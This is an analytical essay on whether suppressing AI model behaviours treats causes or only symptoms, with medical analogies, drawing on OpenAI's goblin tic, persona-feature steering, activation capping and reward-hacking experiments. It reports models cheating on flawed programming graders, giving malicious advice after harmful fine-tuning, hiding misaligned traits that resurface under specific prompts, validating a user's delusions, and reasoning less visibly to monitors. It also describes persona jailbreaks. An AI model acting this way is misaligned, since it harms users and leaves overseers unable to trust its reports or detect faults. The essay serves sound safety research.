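
Relieving symptoms can be worthwhile even when the cause goes untreated. Levodopa and the implanted defibrillator both help people whose disease continues, and an instruction that stops a coding model from mentioning goblins can spare users a nuisance while the cause of the behavior remains. But once a treatment for the cause exists, relieving only the symptoms can mean that patients go without it. Inhaled steroids made relievers alone hard to justify in asthma, and a drug that slowed Parkinson's disease would make levodopa alone hard to justify too.

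## The instruction that told a coding model not to mention goblins

OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins treated a symptom that was unusually easy to trace, because anyone could count how often the word appeared and OpenAI published much of what it found.

### Where the goblins clustered

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

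The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time it had a clear center. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, compared with the rest of ChatGPT, that is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

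times as many. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread more evenly.

A playful prompt explains some of this. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI took the model's answers from reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, that figure would have been about half.

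The comparison doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI's account describes no such test. Training reinforced the mentions of goblins in either case.

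### How the habit left the personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a model uses the same weights in every setting, so training in one can change its answers in others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. In an invented example, if goblin mentions doubled from 80 to 160 per thousand Nerdy answers, they would also double from 1 to 2 per thousand ordinary ones, so the habit could spread to all of ChatGPT and still look like a quirk of one personality.

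The next stage of training could then make it worse. OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes answers under the Nerdy prompt, and the reward favors playful ones.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so goblins appear in more of what the model writes.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
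5. A model that learns from those examples mentions goblins more readily still.

Reusing the answers for fine-tuning gave the habit a second cause, independent of the reward, because fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the whole example, including any goblin in it. Removing the reward alone would therefore not end the habit, just as closing a contaminated well doesn't cure the people already infected, who can still infect others.

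GPT-5.5 seems to have picked up the habit this way. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. When OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is good evidence, but OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without those examples, which would settle the question. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran controlled experiments on a similar question with two small open models. They fine-tuned the models under one of 15 prompts on answers that always included the word "goblin", then counted how often the word appeared under the other prompts.

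How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% of its answers under others. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which is similar to Nerdy, goblin mentions were about 62 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under others, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. In general, a habit spread further when the training prompt produced internal activity close to the model's activity with no special prompt. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a shared default character influences the model's behavior in every setting, and training under a prompt close to that character changes it.

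If OpenAI's models work in the same way, the Nerdy reward alone might have caused only a little goblin talk outside that personality, and reusing the answers as general training examples may have caused more of it. The comparison is loose, though, because the small models learned from examples in which every answer mentioned a goblin, while OpenAI's model learned from a reward that slightly favored such answers.

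### Four fixes for one word

OpenAI made four changes, which acted at different points.

| Fix | What it changed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompts available to ChatGPT users | The model's weights, and goblins in other conversations |
| Removing the reward | Later reinforcement learning | Existing models, and answers already saved as examples |
| Filtering creature words out of the data | What later models learn from | Existing models |
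| Adding an instruction to Codex | What GPT-5.5 reads in OpenAI's coding tool | The weights, and GPT-5.5 in other products |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 visibly reduced GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins. Nerdy had produced two-thirds of them, so we would expect a drop even though the model itself had not changed. A company that tracked only the total could have mistaken the drop for a cure. GPT-5.5 was then released without the personality, but it mentioned goblins more.

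OpenAI needed both upstream fixes, removing the reward and filtering the data. Unfiltered old answers would have kept reinforcing the habit after the reward was gone, and the reward, if kept, could have led to new answers mentioning goblins in the next round of examples. The filter is the cruder fix because it removes particular words, and a model that tends to use whimsical metaphors might use other words instead.

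None of this helped GPT-5.5, because its training had already begun. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added the instruction. Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant. The list matches the words that OpenAI found in the training data, which probably explains why it includes pigeons.

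Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* noted that the line appeared twice in a file OpenAI had published. It also described chat logs, posted by a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently to mean roughly "thingy". That agent was not Codex, so it would not have received OpenAI's instruction.

### A reasonable stopgap

Adding the instruction was sensible. As far as anyone knows, the only harm came from the mentions of goblins themselves, which annoyed some users and made some sentences vaguer, so stopping the mentions also stops the harm. Retraining GPT-5.5 to get rid of a word would have been excessive.

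The instruction also hid very little. Anyone could read it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, so users could see how the model behaved without them. If OpenAI had instead trained GPT-5.5 against the word, as Anthropic trained two models against its blackmail test, users would have had no instruction to remove. As with morphine for abdominal pain, treating the symptom didn't stop anyone from looking for the cause. OpenAI searched the data, changed the training and built new tools for auditing its models' behavior.

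The goblins showed that a reward meant for one personality could change how a model talks to everyone. A company that only added the instruction would have stopped the goblin mentions but kept a training process that could spread a worse habit in the same way.

It is less clear how well the instruction worked, because OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public complaints up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. The complaints it collected about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, concern dense wording and repeated explanations, not goblins. This is what we would expect if the upstream fixes worked, but the reviewers chose their sources by hand and did not measure how common any habit was. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing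 the same word counts for its later models that it published for models up to GPT-5.5.

### If the reward had spread something else

OpenAI noticed the goblin references because people found them funny, then irritating, and because the word is easy to search for. It still took OpenAI from November to March to connect them to a reward.

The wrong test could miss the goblins. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of trying to get GPT-5.5 and earlier models to mention goblins in response to short, single questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned a goblin. The post presents this as evidence that the habit did not come from reinforcement learning, which turned out to be wrong. The habit showed up in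 metaphors during ordinary work, so these questions were unlikely to elicit it.

If the Nerdy reward had slightly favored answers that agree with the user, OpenAI would have had no odd word to notice and no simple way to filter the behavior. The company had already faced a similar problem in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too ready to validate whatever users said. Wu and colleagues recount that standard evaluations and user preference signals did not reveal the change, and that OpenAI withdrew the update after its release.

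Users may not complain about such a habit, either. The same review describes experiments with 2,405 people in which advice from a validating assistant made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they liked and trusted the validating assistants more. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned five models to be warmer, and their error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also affirmed more false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad, but their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. A personality that a company introduces to please users can therefore do damage that the company won't learn about from those users or its usual tests.

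A prompt instruction would be a much weaker remedy here. A list of forbidden phrases can stop a model from calling every question excellent, but the model may still agree with a wrong answer in plainer words.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an instruction would stop another hidden fault, reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted any answer whose own test function ran without an error. The model learned to submit wrong solutions with empty tests. It did this in 41.8% of answers with no special prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly forbade it.

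Instructions sometimes work better than this. When the same researchers trained the model to accept harmful requests, a safety prompt cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 26%. Before that training, the model had accepted none, so the prompt left about a quarter of the fault in place. That would be tolerable for goblin mentions in a coding tool but not for dangerous answers.

Changing the training procedure worked much better. While the model practiced programming under one prompt, Zhao and colleagues also had it answer with no special prompt, and penalized it for drifting away from how the original model would have answered:

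total penalty = failure on the task + 0.05 × drift from the original model with no prompt

They left the faulty grader alone. The table shows how often the resulting models cheated.

| Prompt during the test | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The programming prompt used in training | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| No special prompt | 41.8% | 0% |
| "Helpful assistant" prompt | 54.7% | 0% |
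| Prompt forbidding the cheat | 53.6% | 0% |

The model kept most of what it had learned, solving 44% of the problems under the programming prompt, compared with 45% after ordinary training and 38% before training. Penalizing drift under the training prompt itself also stopped the cheating, but the model then improved by less than three percentage points. The researchers suggest that their version works because a reward can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it, and the penalty makes the model less likely to try it.

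A similar penalty also reduced goblin mentions outside the prompt used in training. With it, Qwen3-4B still mentioned goblins in 61% of answers under that prompt, but in only 4.5% under other prompts, down from 39%. A penalty like this might have kept OpenAI's goblins within the Nerdy personality, where some users presumably enjoyed them. These results come from small models, though, and the cheating experiment tested only one simple cheat. The method also assumes that the original model's ordinary behavior is worth preserving. If OpenAI had applied it to a model that had already learned from the goblin examples, the penalty would have preserved the goblin mentions.

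## Holding a model's persona features within a normal range

The penalty that stopped a small model from cheating works only during training. If a finished model has picked up a bad character, or slips into one partway through a conversation, a developer can adjust the features behind it. The simplest way is to subtract a feature at every word. A newer method measures the feature first and corrects it only when it is too low or too high.

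### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o models give malicious answers to unrelated questions by fine-tuning each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Their comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning had four steps:

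1. They gave both versions 44 questions that might bring out malicious answers, and recorded the activity of 2.1 million features.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept 1,000.
3. They amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which ones made it malicious.
4. They adjusted the steering strength for the most promising features and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

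The "toxic persona" feature ranked tenth by activity but had the strongest effect on behavior in steering experiments.

To suppress malicious answers in the fine-tuned models, the researchers subtracted the toxic persona as strongly as they could without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. That limit is tolerable in an experiment but would be far too high for a product.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a similar comparison in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature returned the misconduct rate of fine-tuned models almost to its original level. Steering it the other way in ordinary models produced misconduct rates of up to 62%.

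One feature doesn't account for every fault, though. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. Amplifying a sarcasm feature did increase them. A developer who subtracted only the toxic persona feature might therefore stop the model from suggesting bank robbery without stopping it from giving bad advice about cars.

### Two hundred harmless examples

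Retraining the model on about 200 harmless examples after the insecure-code training removed the misconduct that the 44 questions measured. The retrained model needs no steering, so the developer doesn't have to accept more incoherent answers to get fewer malicious ones. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but after 720 examples some kinds were still more common than before the insecure-code training.

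Producing the behavior took 6,000 examples, and stopping it took about 200. The trait may never have been very deep, or the retraining may have taught the model only when not to show it.

### Was the trait removed or covered over?

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait in situations that the standard questions don't cover. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, many more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, as in the harmful training data, it gave them about ten times as often.

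Even that higher rate was only 0.41%. With the same prompt, models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave malicious answers 25% of the time. Retraining therefore seems to have removed most of the trait even where it was easiest to bring out, but a trace remained that would not show up in answers to the standard questions.

Mixing harmful and harmless examples in the same training run hid much more. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22% with the Python prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. The resulting model gave harmless answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were malicious. This is masking, because a developer who relied on the standard questions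 would think the harmless data had solved the problem.

Some quick recoveries may also result from differences in length between the harmful and harmless training answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the harmful behavior, and the model then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model malicious again. Wang and colleagues used a different model and mostly different data, so their result may not have this flaw. It would still be worth repeating their experiment with harmless examples that match the harmful ones in length and format.

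Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, proposes a more direct test. If a fix has removed a trait, eliciting that trait should take stronger steering than it did before the fix. Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B, edited the weights to delete them, and then steered the edited model toward bad behavior with increasing strength. The bad behavior returned at the same steering strength as in an unedited model, so by this test the edit had only masked the trait.

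Nadaf also removed the directions from a fine-tuned model's activity while it was answering, which cut malicious answers by only 36%, a much weaker effect than Vetter and colleagues found. One possible reason is that subtraction can push a feature below zero, while Nadaf's method stops at zero. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced malicious answers from 27.7% to none, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. All of these results come from one model.

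The timing and method of an intervention both affect its results. Nadaf cites an experiment on a smaller model in which researchers steered away from the bad persona during harmful fine-tuning, and malicious answers rose from 24% to 51%. The researchers attributed the rise to training compensating for the steering. They ran each version only once, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Harmful fine-tuning could also damage a model in more than one way. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) distinguishes weakening a model's safety training from strengthening a bad character, and notes that both produce the same behavior. Vetter and colleagues found signs of both. Features for deception and manipulation became more active, while features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Subtracting a bad character may do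 little to restore the weakened assistant features.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that shows how far a model is from its usual character, the helpful assistant. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and answered the same questions as itself. The researchers then subtracted:

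Assistant Axis = average activity as itself − average activity in character

A high reading on this axis means the model is close to its usual character, and a low reading means it has moved toward a different one.

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns in each. Readings stayed high when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reading, but only about 10% of the change since the previous turn. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual loss of character, although emotional conversations tend to contain several messages in a row that lower the reading.

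In one of these conversations, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama missed clear signs that a user was suicidal and encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind.

A low reading is a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean danger. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, recorded the reading, and then made a harmful request. Lower readings generally went with more compliance (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

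### A floor under the reading

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the reading from falling too low. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer and *v* is the Assistant Axis, with a length of 1, the reading is *h · v*. Capping compares it with a floor, τ, and changes the activity to

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) × v

Suppose the floor is 5. If the reading is 2, the difference is −3, so capping adds 3 along the axis and brings the reading up to 5. If the reading is 7, the difference is +2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so capping adds nothing.

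The researchers set the floor using readings from 912,000 responses, some by the model as itself and some in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th, the value that a quarter of the readings fall below, gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving the model's abilities. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

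The researchers tested these settings on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, such jailbreaks had succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models studied. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. A reduction of that size would leave roughly 26% to 35% succeeding, a large improvement but not a reliable defense.

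Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores. The emotional intelligence test matters because holding a model to a professional manner could make it colder.

The researchers also replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, this time with capping applied. Qwen responded to the delusions with appropriate caution, and Llama recognized the signs of serious distress and encouraged contact with other people.

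These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Lu and colleagues chose the floor and the layers by comparing many settings on the same jailbreaks and ability tests. The replayed conversations are a partial check, but there were only a few.

### A fixed dose and a dose for an abnormal reading

Constant steering resembles a fixed dose of insulin, which a patient takes whatever their blood sugar. Capping is closer to an extra dose that the patient takes only after a high reading, in an amount that depends on how high it is. The difference shows up when the same model has different readings at different moments:

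| Reading before treatment | After constant steering (add 3) | After capping (floor of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 |

The fixed dose is too small for the lowest reading and unnecessary for the highest. Since steering one feature often changes others, the unnecessary dose risks side effects with no benefit.

But the floor that Lu and colleagues chose is also close to the average reading for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping adjusts readings that aren't clearly abnormal. If ordinary readings spread evenly around their average, it would adjust about half of them, many only slightly. A floor at the 1st percentile would adjust far fewer, but it gave a worse balance in the tests.

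Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of dose in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. Untreated, the model cheated 27% of the time. The researchers then found a direction linked to cheating and capped the model's activation along it, so the treatment acted only when the activation rose too high. This reduced cheating to 3% or less and had little effect on the model's ability to solve ordinary problems.

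One version of constant steering did even better. Meek and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a direction that favored honest solutions, then added it at every word of the model's reasoning. The model stopped cheating, and its success on ordinary problems rose from 75% to 82%. A plain instruction not to cheat also worked well, with a cheating rate of 2%, though the researchers expect instructions to lose their effect in very long sessions.

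So a conditional dose isn't always more effective, but it changes the model's activity less, which should mean fewer side effects. Researchers could check this by repeating Ong and colleagues' measurements of 67 behaviors with capping instead of constant steering.

### When the normal range is wrong

A conditional treatment depends on the accuracy of the reading that triggers it. Lu and colleagues set their floor using English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) compared that floor with the ordinary activity of Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The model's activity was above the floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages. With capping on, a user writing in Swahili or Spanish would get an altered model even when nothing was wrong.

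The change would generally be largest in languages with the least text online. The axis also differs between languages. The cosine similarity with the English direction is 0.911 for a direction computed in Spanish, but only 0.378 for one computed in Swahili. Pushing a model along the English axis while it writes Swahili would therefore partly move it in a direction that has little to do with being an assistant in that language.

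Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect answers. It might even help, because models tend to comply with more harmful requests in such languages. But a developer would need to set and test the floor separately for each language, just as hospitals use different normal ranges for children and adults.

A model's reading may also return to normal without its behavior improving. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models partway through long, real coding sessions. In a new chat, a model would typically say that it had no favorite programming language, but after hours of coding it might name Python without hesitation. When the researchers steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, the reading recovered, but the score for assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3.

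This result looks like that of the drugs that raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, but it's weak evidence against capping. Ding and colleagues used constant steering at one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once. The behavior tested, having a favorite programming language, is also harmless, and capping might work better on the dangerous answers it was designed to prevent.

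Their other results are a better reason for caution. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models became noticeably less assistant-like. Lu and colleagues had found little drift in coding conversations, but those ended after 15 turns. The length of the sessions may explain some of the difference, though the two groups also measured drift differently.

### What capping leaves untouched

Capping doesn't change the model's weights or the training that made it prone to drift, so it reduces drift only while it is in use, just as levodopa relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease only while patients take it.

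Capping also does nothing about faults in the Assistant itself. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed too readily with its users, the problem was in the model's usual character. A floor based on that character's average reading might have held the fault in place. Capping doesn't distinguish between other characters either, so it restrains a harmless storyteller as well as a dangerous character.

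Capping can also mask drift, because the corrected reading never falls below the floor, however far the conversation pushes the model. A developer who wants to use the axis as a warning has to record the reading before the correction. Caps at earlier layers affect even this reading, so the most informative one comes from a layer before the first cap.

### Evidence for keeping it on

Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge. They tested no frontier models, and they switched off Qwen's extended reasoning. Other language models played the distressed users, and may not write the way people in distress do.

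A developer would first need results from tests that weren't used to choose the settings. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much loss of ability is acceptable, choosing the strongest steering within that limit, and then keeping that setting. Later held-out tests can reveal a failure, but the developer can't use them to pick a setting that scores better. For capping, those tests should include long sessions, many languages, and ordinary, legitimate requests to play a character.

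The next step would be a randomized comparison in real use. The developer could randomly assign conversations to capping or to the best available alternative, then have reviewers who don't know which conversations were capped look for harmful answers. A simpler treatment than capping may be enough. Ding and colleagues restored assistant-like answers in nearly all of their models with a reminder of about 78 word pieces. Where a model's answers could endanger someone, the developer should give every user the protection already known to work and test whether adding capping improves on it.

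If capping reduced serious harm in such a trial without making other answers worse, keeping it on would be reasonable even if nobody fully understood why models drift. The developer would still need to check it with each new version of the model, because training can move the axis and change the normal range. The developer could replay a sample of difficult conversations with capping off and, if the model now handled them safely, stop capping.

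## When suppressing a feature is an adequate fix

Capping a model's drift may be worth doing even if nobody understands why the model drifts, but training a model against a blackmail test mostly hid a problem that better training could address. Both fixes are suppression, so knowing that a fix suppresses a behavior isn't enough to judge whether it is adequate. The table compares the main cases from medicine and AI. In the medical rows, an upstream fix means a treatment for a cause of the disease.

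| Target and fix | On the path to harm? | Other outcomes measured | Sign still visible? | Upstream fix? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra heartbeats (encainide, flecainide) | Doubtful | Deaths, once CAST began | No | Partly, by reopening arteries | Deaths more than doubled |
| Low HDL cholesterol (CETP drugs) | Probably not | Heart attacks, deaths | No | Yes, lowering LDL | No clear benefit from raising HDL; one drug increased deaths |
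| HIV in the blood (drug combinations) | Yes | Illness, deaths, side effects | Yes, viral load rises again if treatment fails | The drugs act on the cause | Fewer people became seriously ill or died |
| Lethal heart rhythm (defibrillator) | Yes, the last step | Deaths | Yes | Not for the scar | 31% lower risk of death |
| Abdominal pain (morphine) | Pain is itself a harm | Errors in diagnosis | Yes, on scans | Often, by surgery | Relief with no clear loss of accuracy |
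| Parkinson's symptoms (levodopa) | Symptoms are much of the harm | Progression, involuntary movements | Partly | None | Lasting relief |
| Breathlessness (salmeterol without a steroid) | Partly | Asthma deaths | Poorly | Yes, inhaled steroids | 9 asthma deaths, against 0 on placebo |
| Refusals of harmless requests (steering) | The refusals were the nuisance | Help with harmful requests | Yes, with steering off | Not tested | Fewer needless refusals, more harmful help |
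| Blackmail on a test (training on similar scenarios) | A sign of wider misconduct | Broader audits | No | Yes, better safety training | Near-perfect test scores, little gain elsewhere |
| Goblin mentions (prompt instruction) | The mentions were the harm | None published | Yes, users could delete the instruction | Yes, for later models | Reasonable stopgap, size of effect unknown |
| "Toxic persona" feature (steering) | Yes | Coherence of answers | No, if the feature is also the alarm | Yes, better data | Fewer malicious answers, up to 10% incoherent |
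| Drift from the Assistant (capping) | Partly | Four ability tests | Only in readings from before the cap | None known | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks |

Anthropic's suppression of test recognition is not in the table because it was a diagnostic test and not a fix.

No single column predicts the result. Suppression was sensible for abdominal pain and for the goblins, even though upstream fixes existed for both. The defibrillator helps even though it leaves the heart disease as it was. In the rows with the worst results, either the target was not clearly on the causal path to harm, or the fix also removed the sign that would have alerted people to trouble.

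The table can't show how often suppression fails, because several of its cases are famous for having gone badly. A broader sample is not very encouraging either. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs the FDA approved early based on a surrogate do not reach full approval after trials that measure clinical outcomes.

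### Four premises

The argument that these medical cases should guide AI developers has four premises:

1. A treatment can improve a marker that predicts harm while leaving the harm as it was or making it worse.
2. Relieving an effect without treating its cause can still be the right decision.
3. What separates good suppression from bad is a matter of causes and measurements, and does not depend on biology.
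4. Features and test scores are related to the harm a model does in roughly the way that markers are related to a patient's health.

If all four are true, developers should ask about a suppressed feature much of what doctors have learned to ask about a suppressed symptom.

Trials and mathematical proofs have shown that a better marker can go with a worse outcome. Liu and colleagues survey later results that make this claim more precise. In 2020, Yin and colleagues found conditions that researchers can check in their data and that rule out this surrogate paradox for the average patient. Individual patients can still be harmed when the average is good. In 2021, Ma and colleagues worked out limits on the share of people whose marker looks favorable while their own outcome gets worse.

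Levodopa and the defibrillator show that a treatment can be right even if it leaves the underlying disease in place. But doctors in the 1980s would have put the heart drugs in the same category, so this principle supports a particular treatment only after someone has measured what that treatment does.

The premise about biology is partly true. Prentice's condition refers only to a treatment, a marker and an outcome, and Schultzberg could apply the statistics of surrogate endpoints to software with little change. But we can only learn from the mathematics what can happen. How often it happens depends on the system, and hearts are very different from neural networks, so we can't use the death toll in CAST to estimate how often steering does harm. Developers can still use medicine's list of ways to fail and some of its methods for catching failures.

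Comparing features to medical markers is the weakest step. A blood pressure reading means much the same thing in every patient, whereas researchers find a feature with one method in one model and name it by looking at examples. Steering can show that the feature affects behavior, but not that the behavior leads to harm. A feature that predicts misbehavior well may also be a poor surrogate. *Artificial intelligence surrogates* discusses AI models trained on untreated patients to predict an outcome, and warns that the properties of a good predictor differ from those of a good surrogate. A detector trained on a model's ordinary activity could similarly be unreliable once steering has changed that activity.

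The advice for language model developers is inferred from medical trials by analogy, and no one in either field has tested that inference directly.

### How far to trust a feature reading

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, used to aim mainly to understand their mechanisms fully. Over the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has moved toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding a model has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses such tools in monitoring its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

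That seems the right level of trust for features too. A high reading on a deception feature is a good reason to investigate, but a developer with no other evidence should not take reassurance from a low one.

The translation tools illustrate why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. It does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

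Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward practical problems where experiments can show whether the work is helping.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field believes. In early audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units had one main job, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, researchers will find it easier to choose what to suppress. They will still have to measure what else changes, because knowing one neuron's job doesn't reveal how the rest of the network will respond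 without it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A developer who wants to catch a known kind of harmful output may do better with such a classifier than with a feature.

### Six questions for a developer

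The cases suggest six questions to answer before relying on suppression:

1. Is the behavior itself the harm, or a sign of something wider?
2. Does the feature cause the harm?
3. Did anyone compare other outcomes with a control, on held-out tests?
4. Does another way of detecting the problem remain?
5. What happens if the suppression lapses?
6. What does waiting for an upstream fix cost?

These questions are an inference from the table, not an established standard, and they have no passing score. The answer to the first question made most of the others unimportant for goblins but urgent for blackmail.

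If the behavior is itself the harm, the developer can check the fix by counting how often the behavior still occurs after the feature is suppressed. The developer needs held-out tests if the behavior is a sign of a wider problem.

To show that a feature causes harm, researchers should amplify and suppress the feature and measure both the harm itself and the behavior they expect to lead to it. A feature for a cheerful tone might fully control how often a model uses exclamation marks but have no effect on how often it gives bad advice.

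Developers can't test for every side effect, but they can choose sensibly which behaviors to test. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depends mainly on the behavior measured and less on the behavior steered. Some behaviors seem to shift under many kinds of steering, so every set of tests should include them. The tests also need enough prompts to detect side effects. Even with 96 prompts, the smallest effect the researchers could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, about half the size of a typical side effect. A test with a dozen prompts would probably miss most side effects.

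Records of earlier fixes can help in choosing tests, but only if the new fix is the same kind as the earlier ones. Schultzberg's method assumes that past and future changes come from the same population, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper. If a company has learned from 200 prompt edits how well its tests predict complaints, it still knows very little about how well those tests predict complaints when the fix is steering.

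A second way of detecting the problem has to be unaffected by the suppression, as a CT scan is unaffected by morphine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. One of these, reading a model's written reasoning, may already be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who suppresses a feature now should not assume that the second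 way of detecting the problem will still work next year.

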